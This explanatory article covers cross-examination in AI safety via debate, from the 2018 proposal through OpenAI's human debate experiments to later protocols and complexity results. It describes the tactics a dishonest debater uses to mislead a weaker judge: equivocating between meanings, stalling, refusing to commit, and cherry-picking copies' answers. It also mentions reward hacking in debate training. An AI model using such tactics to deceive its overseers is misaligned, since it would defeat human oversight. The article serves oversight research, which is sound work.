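# Cross-examination in AI debate, and how an honest debater's revisions can be used against it

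## What is AI safety via debate, and what made questioning necessary?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer, or even check, without help. Two systems, usually copies of the same model, argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who knows less than they do. The judge's verdict supplies the reward they learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers there and elsewhere have since changed its rules. One change, cross-examination, lets a debater question copies of its opponent and quote the answers to the judge. OpenAI researchers introduced it after running debates between people, in which a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous phrase to mean whatever suited them at the time.

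### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues started from the limits of human supervision. People can show a machine how to do some tasks. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but they can recognise when these are done well. Supervision is harder still when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person would then have to decide whether the criticism is sound, which may be just as difficult because criticisms can also be flawed. In debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until they reach a point the person can judge.

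In the debate game, both debaters see the question and state an answer (they may state the same one), then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's errors pass. The scheme rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues presented this as an empirical claim, which could hold in some settings and fail in others.

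"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. The debaters have followed a single line of argument rather than listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. If both are strong debaters, the way that line ended is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue. An amateur can judge two professional Go players in much the same way, by watching one game and counting the score.

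The example also matters for cross-examination because of how it treats a debater that changes its argument. Suppose Alice, on hearing the case for Bali, had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii. Irving and colleagues held that she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, and a debater that switches arguments admits defeat. They granted that this is unnatural among people, who learn from one another as they talk, but they were describing the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments they have. Their account doesn't cover a debater that is still learning or that finds its own mistake partway through a debate.

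The paper's one experiment also bears on whether debaters should be free to change their story. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could win on any wrong digit without committing to one. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% and 59.7%. Neither player in this toy game could lie about a pixel, so the result is weak evidence about arguments in English, but it was an early reason to make dishonest debaters commit to one story.

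The purpose of debate is to train a model, rather than to settle a single question, and after training a user can take the model's answer without holding a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a single transcript gives little reason to trust the winner. It counts as evidence only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. A debate rule therefore has its effect through the behaviour it rewards over many debates. If a rule exposes liars but also makes truthful debaters lose some debates they would have won, training will push models away from whatever truthful habit the rule punished.

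Researchers have begun to run this kind of training on capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model both write mathematical solutions and critique them, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer than in training without a critic, but the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques to stop the critic from winning almost every time. The benefit of debate also seems to depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged better after debates, but weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings.

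### From free text to structured rounds

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the game with people. Debaters who understood a tricky physics problem stood in for the two AI systems, and judges who did not understand it had to find the right answer. The honest debater defended the correct answer and tried not to mislead, while the dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means might win. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with judges spending at most ten minutes on each debate, in *Writeup*, their account of the project.

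Debates in free text did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In theory, the honest debater can steer the discussion to the flaw in the other side's case and keep it there. In practice, the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. Both sides often ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most appealing points.

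In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant, and added another question. Barnes and colleagues knew that the dishonest debater was stalling. A judge could not have known this from the words alone, because the reply looks like a fair request for precision, which an honest debater should also make when a question is vague.

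The dishonest debater could also control the framework by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then filling in the pieces with true claims. This left the honest debater with no false statement to attack.

The judge could not have fixed this by reading more carefully. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists arguing about a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each says the other has made a mistake, and the listener cannot tell which complaint to pursue. The debaters do know which mistake is real, so the team looked for a format that would use their knowledge.

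The resulting rules divide a debate into rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, and each supports its position with two to four smaller claims, all within 250 characters. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, and its opponent either concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This step, called recursion, repeats until the debate reaches a set depth or no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides the last round, using earlier rounds only for context, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

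The team had not settled who should choose which objection to pursue, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) set out later rules in which a debater had to give up a small part of its score to make the choice. A debater that knows where the mistake is can do this because it will regain those points when it wins.

Counting prime numbers shows how recursion is meant to work. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It has to support the total with smaller counts, say five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater objects to the first count, because there are only four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The next round covers only that count, so the dishonest debater can no longer change the subject. After another round or two, the judge has only a handful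 of numbers to check.

Recursion depends on the honest debater knowing which step to challenge. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate, even though both know that its conclusion is false. The honest debater then has no good reason to pursue one step over another, and almost any step the judge examines will turn out to be sound. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this in 2020. Later protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), avoid the problem for arguments that can survive small errors in their parts. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a debater loses if its opponent can show that its argument is too sensitive to such errors. Cross-examination arose from a different problem, which can occur even when the honest debater knows exactly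 what is wrong.

### The ambiguity problem

In the next round of the prime example, the dishonest debater has to defend its count of five primes up to 10. It claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first claim is true, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second depends on whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the total of five does not follow. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime and the claim is false. The debater can keep defending its count as long as nobody makes it say which meaning it intended.

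Barnes and colleagues gave the general form of the trick. The dishonest debater argues:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

A dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable readings. The first, X1, is true but does not imply Y, while the second, X2, implies Y but is false, so the argument fails on either reading. The dishonest debater can still answer each objection by saying it meant X1 when the honest debater disputes that X is true, and X2 when the honest debater disputes that X implies Y.

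This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend. Here X2 is the bold claim and X1 the modest one. In an ordinary conversation, a listener who hears both claims has some chance of noticing the switch. The switch is harder to notice in a recursive debate, which follows one objection and drops the others. The dishonest debater learns which step is under attack before it has to say what X meant, and the judge, who is focused on the final round, may never see the two readings side by side. The team had introduced recursion to stop evasion, but it made this kind of evasion easier to hide. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because isolating a small part of an argument removes context that helped fix its meaning.

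The team ran into the problem with a question about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

"The iceberg" might mean the whole object, including the air (X2). If the whole object's displacement increased, the water level would rise. But it does not increase, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air leaves the weight practically unchanged. "The iceberg" might also mean the ice alone (X1). The ice's displacement does increase, because more of it ends up below the waterline, but the ice only takes up room that the air took up before, so the water level doesn't change.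 The dishonest debater meant the whole object when challenged on the spill and the ice alone when challenged on the increase.

The honest debater could ask which reading its opponent meant if there were only these two, but the phrase is ambiguous in other ways. The displacement "due to" the iceberg might be the volume of ice under the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, which is larger because it includes the space filled by air. "Weight" also has two meanings, which differ slightly because the iceberg is very slightly buoyant in air. Any of these choices could decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct. When defining a concept precisely takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will remain after every clarification, and the dishonest debater can keep choosing between them.

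The honest debater could try to tell the judge that its opponent earlier needed the total displacement to increase and now defends only an increase for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this might work sometimes but not reliably, even for volume and displacement, which most people can follow. They expected it to work much less well with less familiar concepts. Asking for a definition in the main thread, which contains the arguments and objections that the judge reads, also uses up scarce space. And once the honest debater has chosen its line of attack, the opponent already knows which reading it needs when it answers. This led to the idea of asking outside the main thread, and of asking a copy of the opponent that does not know which reading it needs.

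A simpler remedy is to tell the judge that a debater who makes an ambiguous argument loses. This rule would have caught the argument about the iceberg, but also an honest debater who wrote that the iceberg's displacement stays the same, which is true of the whole object but false of the ice. Barnes and colleagues rejected the rule because both debaters must explain the same unfamiliar concepts in the same few characters, so "the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too".

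## How does a debater cross-examine copies of its opponent?

Cross-examination lets a debater find out what its opponent meant before choosing which part of the argument to attack. The debater questions a snapshot copy of the opponent, saved just after the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy remembers the argument it was making but has seen nothing that came later, so it can't tell which answer would now be convenient.

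Barnes told Filan that being able to question an earlier copy of a debater was one of the things that made the team's version of debate look much more promising to her. It is also an advantage over debates between people, because nobody can save a copy of a person. It is easy to run the same language model again on the transcript as it stood at an earlier point.

### The 2020 rules

Barnes and colleagues made cross-examination an alternative to arguing. Instead of supporting its position with claims of its own, a debater may question its opponent:

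1. The debater picks something from earlier in the debate, which can be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous cross-examination.
2. It writes a question about that text in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the text's author, saved directly after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of the questioner's argument, with a note of who was answering.

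The questioning takes place outside the main thread, so the judge spends no time on it until a debater shows a result. A debater can also follow up on an earlier answer. If a copy's answer contains another vague word, the debater can put its next question to a copy saved just after that answer.

The debater may ask copies of its opponent the same question "a moderate number of times" (Barnes and colleagues suggested ten) and then cherry-pick the answer it shows to the judge. The copies can't communicate with each other.

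If a dishonest debater hasn't decided what its claim means, asking its copies the same question repeatedly will usually produce at least one answer that its opponent can use. If a copy gives a particular answer one time in ten, a debater that asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the copy gives it one time in five, the chance is about 89%.

The same arithmetic applies to an honest debater that words its answer badly one time in ten. The transcript shows whose copy answered, but the rules don't require it to show how many answers the questioner threw away. A judge who sees one odd answer can't tell whether it was typical or the worst of ten, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

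### What the judge should assume

At the end of a debate, the judge compares a claim on its own with the claim plus the objection to it, and decides which is more accurate and helpful. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or been misleading, that debater should lose. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because the honest debater would have objected if it were false.

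These instructions let the judge look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing one whole case against the other, which Barnes and colleagues thought could be much harder. A judge who doesn't understand displacement can still notice that a debater defined it in two incompatible ways.

Elsewhere in the rules, the judge hears that *exactly* one player is trying to be helpful and make true claims. That was accurate for the experiments, in which one person played each role. "At least one" also covers two debaters who honestly agree. Under either wording, if the judge catches one debater lying, the other must be honest.

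Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that both debaters may well lie in training, which would make the assumption false. They argued that this need not matter in the long run. If judges prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy, however they judge debates between two liars. They were less sure how a model would learn to be honest. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for lying a little less, so the model may never learn the winning strategy. One reader replied in the comments that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more often will tend to get caught first. That would give the more truthful debater some advantage, although it depends on how strictly judges punish lies about side issues.

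The instructions are less useful to a judge who suspects an honest mistake. An honest debater can be wrong, and may realize this partway through the debate. The judge then has to decide whether the changed answer is evidence of a lie.

### Ceding an objection

The rules give a debater one way to accept a correction, which is to cede an objection instead of challenging it. The objection then becomes part of the debater's own argument, and the debate moves on. If the debater challenges the objection, it may decide the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues compared challenging to being "happy to die on the hill" of whether the objection was correct.

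Suppose an honest debater writes that the iceberg's displacement stays the same when the air escapes. Its opponent objects that the displacement of the ice alone goes up. The objection is correct but doesn't undermine the honest debater's conclusion about the water level. The honest debater can cede the point and add the correction to its argument, whereas challenging the objection would risk losing the whole debate on a point where its opponent is right. This is more lenient than the 2018 proposal, which treated switching to a new argument as admitting defeat.

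However, ceding an objection affects what the judge believes. If the debaters cede every objection before the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the current round immediately. The judge is then instructed to assume that each ceded objection would more likely than not have stood up in a debate, and that no other claim is open to an obvious objection.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that a judge should not assume an objection is probably good because the other debater ceded to it. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, however poor the objection is. The honest debater should challenge it only if that gives a better chance of winning than ceding would. If the honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging and 90% of the time by ceding, it should cede, even though judges would have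 rejected the objection in 85% of debates. The judge would then wrongly assume that the objection was probably good.

The ceding rule also covers only objections, and a debater has no similar way to withdraw an answer that one of its copies gave under cross-examination. Ceding does not change existing copies either, so a copy saved before the correction will keep defending the original claim.

### The iceberg, in three cases

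Barnes and colleagues demonstrated the method on the argument that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. Suppose, using invented figures, that the iceberg displaces 90 litres of water, with 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of trapped air below the waterline. Once the air has escaped and the ice has settled, all 90 litres are ice. The volume of ice below the waterline has grown by 20 litres, but the total displacement is unchanged.

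The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent several times whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of both ice and air below the waterline or of the ice alone. The honest debater has not yet said which step of the argument it will attack, and the copy comes from a point before any attack, so the copy cannot tell which meaning is safer.

If **ice only** is the most common answer, the honest debater will have at least one example to quote. It can then accept that the displacement of the ice increases and attack the next step. Water spills over only if the *total* displacement increases, and the opponent has just said that it wasn't talking about the total.

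If "iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. The debater could also point out that the total displacement is the same before and after, which a judge may find easier to follow.

The copy may refuse to answer or reply that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could rephrase the question to address the complaint, then quote the copy if it was still evasive. They also thought a debater that won't say whether a claim is true should be unable to rely on that claim later, because its opponent can show the judge the earlier refusal.

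Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win reliably in the first two situations. The dishonest debater could also mix its answers. But if its copies chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin, ten questions would produce both 99.8% of the time, and the honest debater could show the judge that the answers conflict.

A debater's refusal to choose is harder to deal with, and the researchers said only that they were hopeful about it. A debater may have a good reason to reject both options. For example, "displacement" could also mean the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and an honest expert might well say that the question had left this out. The judge would have to decide whether the expert was being careful or evasive, which judges had already struggled to do in the free-text debates.

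### Counting primes

The published example about prime numbers is simpler, and it shows where the question and answer appear in a debate. The dishonest debater has claimed that there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Before raising any objections, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent what "between 5 and 10" means and tells it to answer using less-than, greater-than and equals signs. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10.

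The second count is wrong under that definition, so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime in the range. The debate moves to that objection, and the honest debater can show the judge the definition it obtained. No further objections stand, so the judge has five numbers to check.

If the copy had said that the range included 5, the honest debater would not have challenged that count and would have objected instead that the parts don't add up to the whole. The dishonest debater loses with either definition, as long as it has to choose one before it knows which objection the honest debater will make.

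This worked largely because of how the question was worded. Mathematical signs left the copy very little room to be vague, and there were only two plausible definitions. A question about an iceberg has no such notation, so the honest debater has to list the possible meanings itself and may leave one out.

### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues were testing their rules on people, who can't be copied, so they described two substitutes for a saved copy.

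The first was good-faith backtracking, in which the debaters discuss beforehand what they mean so that each can predict the other's answers. If one of them gets an answer it didn't expect, the debate goes back to the round that the question was about. The debater who gave the answer confirms it, and the debate resumes from that round, where the other debater can make different moves.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater might expect "ice only" and attack the step from displacement to spilling. If the opponent then says that it meant ice and air, the debate returns to the earlier round with the opponent committed to that answer. The honest debater can now attack the claim that the iceberg sinks, so the dishonest debater gains nothing by switching. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both sides could predict every answer they wanted to use, which amounts to having committed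 to those answers in advance.

Backtracking relies on cooperation, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back so that it never finishes. In the worst case, the game could take exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to learn whether the rule would work for machines, which would not need the substitute. Backtracking also has no penalty for a surprising answer, since a debater who misspoke or thought of something new would only have to replay part of the debate.

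The other substitute used teams of two and was much harsher. One member of each team leaves the room while their partners debate. The partners can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both debaters see and the judge does not. Suppose that Ann, debating Ben, suspects that he has adjusted an answer to suit the current state of the debate. She can challenge it:

1. Ben's teammate comes back and reads the debate and notes, but only up to the point that the question was about. The teammate then answers the same question.
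2. Ann's teammate reads the whole debate so far, along with both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben's teammate.
3. If the guess is correct, Ann's team wins the debate.

Ben's teammate plays the part of the snapshot copy. If Ben has answered consistently and kept good notes, the two answers should look alike, and Ann's teammate can only guess which is which. If Ben has shifted his meaning, his answer should fit the later argument suspiciously well.

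Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they published it and expected it to need some work. Readers soon pointed out a serious problem in the comments. Ann's teammate has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the two answers give no clue. A debater who thinks its chance of persuading the judge is only 30% should therefore challenge an answer at once, even if nothing is wrong with it. Barnes and colleagues also didn't specify what happens after a wrong guess, or when the two answers differ only in style.

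One reader suggested asking both teammates a yes-or-no question and giving the challenger the win if their answers differed. This removes the lucky guess. But the same reader noted that a challenger could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest teammates would probably disagree. Another reader pointed out that the teammates could agree by always answering "yes".

The team later simplified the procedure so that the absent teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination questions directly, and nobody has to guess who wrote what. This gives the debaters a strong reason to leave clear notes, because someone else will have to explain what they meant.

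### Later versions

Other researchers have since used "cross-examination" for related rules that differ in important details. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formally defines a version in which the debaters and the judge can all question independent copies of either debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. In the simplest use, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other gives the location of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the term only for this last kind of exchange, where one side does the computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. This doesn't involve questioning a copy that lacks later context, so results about it don't carry over directly to the 2020 rules.

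The closest recent restatement is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It describes the problem as path-dependent lying, in which a dishonest debater would call a proposition true if the debate went one way and false if it went another. It proposes letting a debater erase its opponent's memory of the current debate at any point and ask the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The debater then takes the answer back into the main debate, where the opponent receives a penalty for contradicting it.

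This is stricter than the 2020 version, which gave a copy 200 characters to explain itself, so it could say that a claim was true of the ice but not of the whole iceberg. Shah and colleagues describe a choice between true and false, with no obvious place for a qualification or a probability. The 2020 rules also let the judge decide whether two answers really conflicted and whether the conflict was evidence of a lie. In the newer description, a contradiction itself brings a penalty, although Shah and colleagues don't specify who decides that one has occurred.

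Erasing memory may also change which questions are worth asking. A snapshot copy remembers the sentence it has just written, so a debater can ask what "displacement" meant in it. An opponent with no memory of the debate could not answer that, so the debater would have to write a proposition that makes sense by itself, such as "when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the total volume of water it pushes aside increases". The debater would need to word it carefully, because any ambiguity would now come from the debater.

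## Why should consistency favour the honest debater?

True claims and sound steps can't lead to a false conclusion, so a dishonest debater's argument must contain an error somewhere. Ambiguous wording lets the debater move the error around so that it is never in the step under attack. Barnes and colleagues argued that cross-examination would keep the error in one place. This shouldn't hurt an honest debater, because its argument has a reading on which every step is correct.

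### The dilemma

Suppose the honest debater asks several copies of its opponent what a disputed phrase means. If they all give the same meaning, the honest debater can find the step that is false under that meaning and object to it. If they give different meanings, it can show the judge two conflicting answers. The dishonest debater should lose either way, provided the judge can recognise the false step or the contradiction.

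Consistency alone doesn't show that a debater is right, since a well-prepared liar can give the same false answer every time. Cross-examination commits the liar to one story, which the rest of the debate then has to test. A judge who rewarded consistency without looking at the disputed step would favour whichever debater had rehearsed better.

Barnes and colleagues expected the effect to extend beyond single phrases. A debater never knows which of its words an opponent will ask about, so it has to settle the details of its argument in advance. The researchers had already tried making debaters commit to claims early, but a debater could still decide later what a claim meant. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask about the meaning too. Debaters can also use it to agree on a set of claims before the main debate.

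A dishonest debater might escape the dilemma by never saying anything definite. Barnes and colleagues considered this the main threat to their argument. They replied that a debater needs specific claims to make a case, and can't easily rely on a claim that one of its copies has refused to endorse.

This only works if the judge notices that the debater is relying on that claim, which may be difficult if the debater has reworded it. The researchers worked through the argument only for ambiguity that a single question can clear up, and they called their case for extending it "hand-wavy". They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

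### From PSPACE to NEXP

There is also a mathematical argument for cross-examination from complexity theory, which groups problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues had replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They then worked out which problems this program could decide by judging two perfect debaters.

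The answer was a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and a computation might pass through most of them. The judge could never run such a computation, but the debaters can lead the judge to one disputed step.

Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because everything the judge learns has to fit in a transcript short enough to read. Barnes and colleagues noted that a computer with enough memory for one transcript could find the winner by trying every possible exchange in turn.

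Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time (for example, 2ⁿ steps for a question of length n). The solution may be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this.

A map-colouring problem shows why separate questioning matters. The map has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and a short program works out whether any two of them share a border. The debate is about whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Nobody could write out a colouring of this size, but a debater who claims that one exists can still be asked about a single region.

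In an ordinary debate, the opponent might ask for the colour of one region and hear "red", then ask about its neighbour and hear "blue". These answers prove very little, because the debater could choose the second to fit the first. If the opponent had asked about the neighbour first, the debater could have called it red.

With cross-examination, the opponent puts the two questions to separate copies, and neither copy sees the other's question. A copy's answer can therefore depend only on the region it is asked about. If the copies are consistent, their possible answers define one complete colouring of the map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. An opponent that can identify those regions can ask about both and show the judge the answers.

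Barnes and colleagues proved the NEXP result in a separate document, which one reader found hard to parse. Evan Hubinger explained what such results mean in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). A training method "accesses" a class of problems if a polynomial-time judge has some strategy that would make an optimal model answer all of them correctly, even if the judge can't verify the answers. Hubinger's updated list, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, placed ordinary debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP.

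One reader of Hubinger's first post objected that no physical machine can solve problems this hard, so a proof about optimal models may not establish that any real model is safe. Another thought it was better to treat the complexity classes as an analogy. People can solve small puzzles from a class that is hard in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy by the formal definition. On either view, the step up to NEXP is a reason to think that separate copies provide something ordinary debate can't, but it doesn't show how often an honest debater would win in front of a person.

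### The Turing-machine example

Barnes and colleagues also showed how cross-examination would work on a long computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed rule, changing a small part of its memory at each step. Suppose a Turing machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and the dishonest debater lies about its final state, meaning everything in its memory at the end. To support the lie, the debater describes the state at the start, halfway through and at the end.

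If the states are short enough to write out, the honest debater can win by repeatedly halving the disputed computation. The dishonest debater's account must contain an error in the first half or the second, so the honest debater challenges the half that contains it. The dishonest debater then has to give the state in the middle of that half, and the honest debater chooses again. Thirty rounds reduce a computation of about a billion steps (2³⁰) to a single step, which the judge can check.

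This fails when one state is longer than the whole debate. The dishonest debater can then give only a short description of the halfway state, and many exact states will fit it. The honest debater can still handle the first round, because it knows which exact state follows from the start and which one would lead to the false ending. The two states differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1), so it asks for that bit and challenges whichever half the answer makes false.

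After two or more rounds, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch may be vague as well. Exponentially many middle states could then fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many could fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater can't narrow these down with any reasonable number of questions, and the dishonest debater can keep adjusting its account to suit the half under challenge.

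Cross-examination solves this by letting the honest debater question copies saved at the start of the game. Barnes and colleagues considered a dishonest debater that has a particular state in mind for every step, and whose copies report each bit of it correctly more than half the time. The honest debater can then proceed as if its opponent had written all the states down:

1. It finds a half of the computation in which the opponent's intended states contain an error, and challenges that half.
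2. It repeats this until the dispute is about a single step, where the next state doesn't follow from the one before.
3. The opponent has to give the few bits that this step involves, which the judge can read.
4. If the opponent gives the bits it originally had in mind, the judge can see that the step is wrong.
5. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the saved copies for that bit until one gives the original value, then shows the judge the conflict.

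The saved copies have no information about which step the debate has reached, so they can't select the value that would help. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the original value, five questions will produce it at least once about 99% of the time.

Answering at random wouldn't help the dishonest debater either, because it would probably give both values of the bit within a few questions. Its only other option is to refuse to answer, which is much harder to justify here than in a debate about icebergs, because nobody can reasonably call "Is this bit 0 or 1?" badly framed.

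### Checking one step of a written computation

The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so they left open whether a real model could carry out the honest strategy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for debates that the honest side could win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with no limit.

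Their theorem on cross-examination covers tasks that take T steps, some of which may require a human to judge a text of length l. It assumes that people always give the same judgement on the same text. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater does about T log T work and the judge about l log T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is, and the honest debater always wins.

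The theorem uses the simple protocol in which debater A writes out every step of the task and debater B names one that it says is wrong. B must also identify the earlier entries that the step depends on. A wins if the step follows from those entries, and otherwise B wins.

If A has done the task correctly, any step B names will pass. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by doing the task itself and comparing steps.

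Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a theorem for debate without cross-examination, using the halving method. In that version, the judge must read a full description of the machine's memory in every round. For a task with a billion steps and a million bits of memory, the judge reads about 30 million bits in total. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the entries for the disputed step, and B can locate each one with a 30-bit address.

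*Debate is efficient with your time* gives an exact count of the bits a judge must read to settle a debate about a computation made of simple logic gates. The judge reads the location of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰). The paper also shows that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In a debate about law or physics, a single yes-or-no decision could still be difficult for the judge.

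These theorems support one half of the dilemma argument. Once A has written everything down, it can't change an earlier step to answer B's objection, so a false answer leaves an error for B to find. But the judge never has to decide whether two answers in ordinary language contradict each other. The theorem also applies only when a person could, in principle, check every step of the written work, and it assumes the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when those judgements are sometimes wrong. They proved a separate theorem for judgements that vary, and in that version the debaters state probabilities.

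### Does penalising inconsistency reward honesty?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a more general argument in a 2024 online discussion of the company's safety work. He explained that a debate theorem describes a game in which answering honestly beats any other strategy. He argued that penalising debaters for contradicting themselves under questioning would help any debater that answers honestly, so training should encourage honesty.

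A reader asked why anyone would hold a debate if they already had an honest strategy to consult. Shah replied that nobody needs to have one beforehand, and that training should lead a model to the honest strategy because that strategy wins.

The reader also objected that the model would now have two goals, to persuade the judge and to avoid changing its position on any smaller claim. It wasn't clear how to score the second goal, including whether all the smaller claims should count equally and what to do if several depended on the same one. A model might learn to make the same smaller claims whichever side it was defending, and then just assert that they supported that side.

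The 2020 rules avoid the scoring problem by leaving the whole verdict to the judge. A separate penalty, like the one in Google DeepMind's 2025 proposal, would require deciding how much to penalise each contradiction.

Shah's argument also assumes that an honest debater will be more consistent than a dishonest one. A penalty for inconsistency that affected 60% of dishonest debaters and 5% of honest ones would strongly favour honesty. If skilled liars learned to give consistent answers while honest debaters kept qualifying and correcting theirs, the same penalty could favour the liars.

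### What the honest debater needs

The dilemma favours the honest debater only if each question has one definite answer. Every bit in the Turing-machine example is either 0 or 1, but many questions in English have no such answer. A reader of the 2020 write-up gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which depends on what "alive" means. Two honest copies could choose different definitions and appear to disagree.

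Barnes and colleagues had difficulty finding physics questions with one clearly right answer. Several seemed suitable until the team tried to write dishonest arguments for them and found that the questions were underspecified, with a reasonable case for another answer. The team also wanted to avoid questions like one about slinkies, where videos showed what happened but none of the debaters or experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Cross-examination seemed promising in their practical examples, but they had chosen questions that suited it.

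**Every copy must also give the same answer**, which can be hard even when all of them are honest. In the map example, anyone who has a valid colouring can make five more by swapping the colours. One honest copy might call a region red while another calls it blue, each using a valid colouring. The debater needs to settle on one colouring before it is copied, or the copies need to share a rule for choosing one. An honest physicist could likewise use "displacement" correctly in either of two senses, and would need to keep to one.

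Dishonest copies have a harder problem because they need to agree on where to hide the error, and the opponent, a copy of the same model, may be able to predict their choice. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose unless they make the same move. Opponents can predict and beat a team that has a predictable way of matching, but teammates who choose at random often won't match.

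An honest debater can safely be predictable, because an opponent gains little from knowing that it will tell the truth. But Barnes and colleagues thought that the game as a whole had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own. Training might then never reach stable strategies, which is a problem for an argument based on optimal play.

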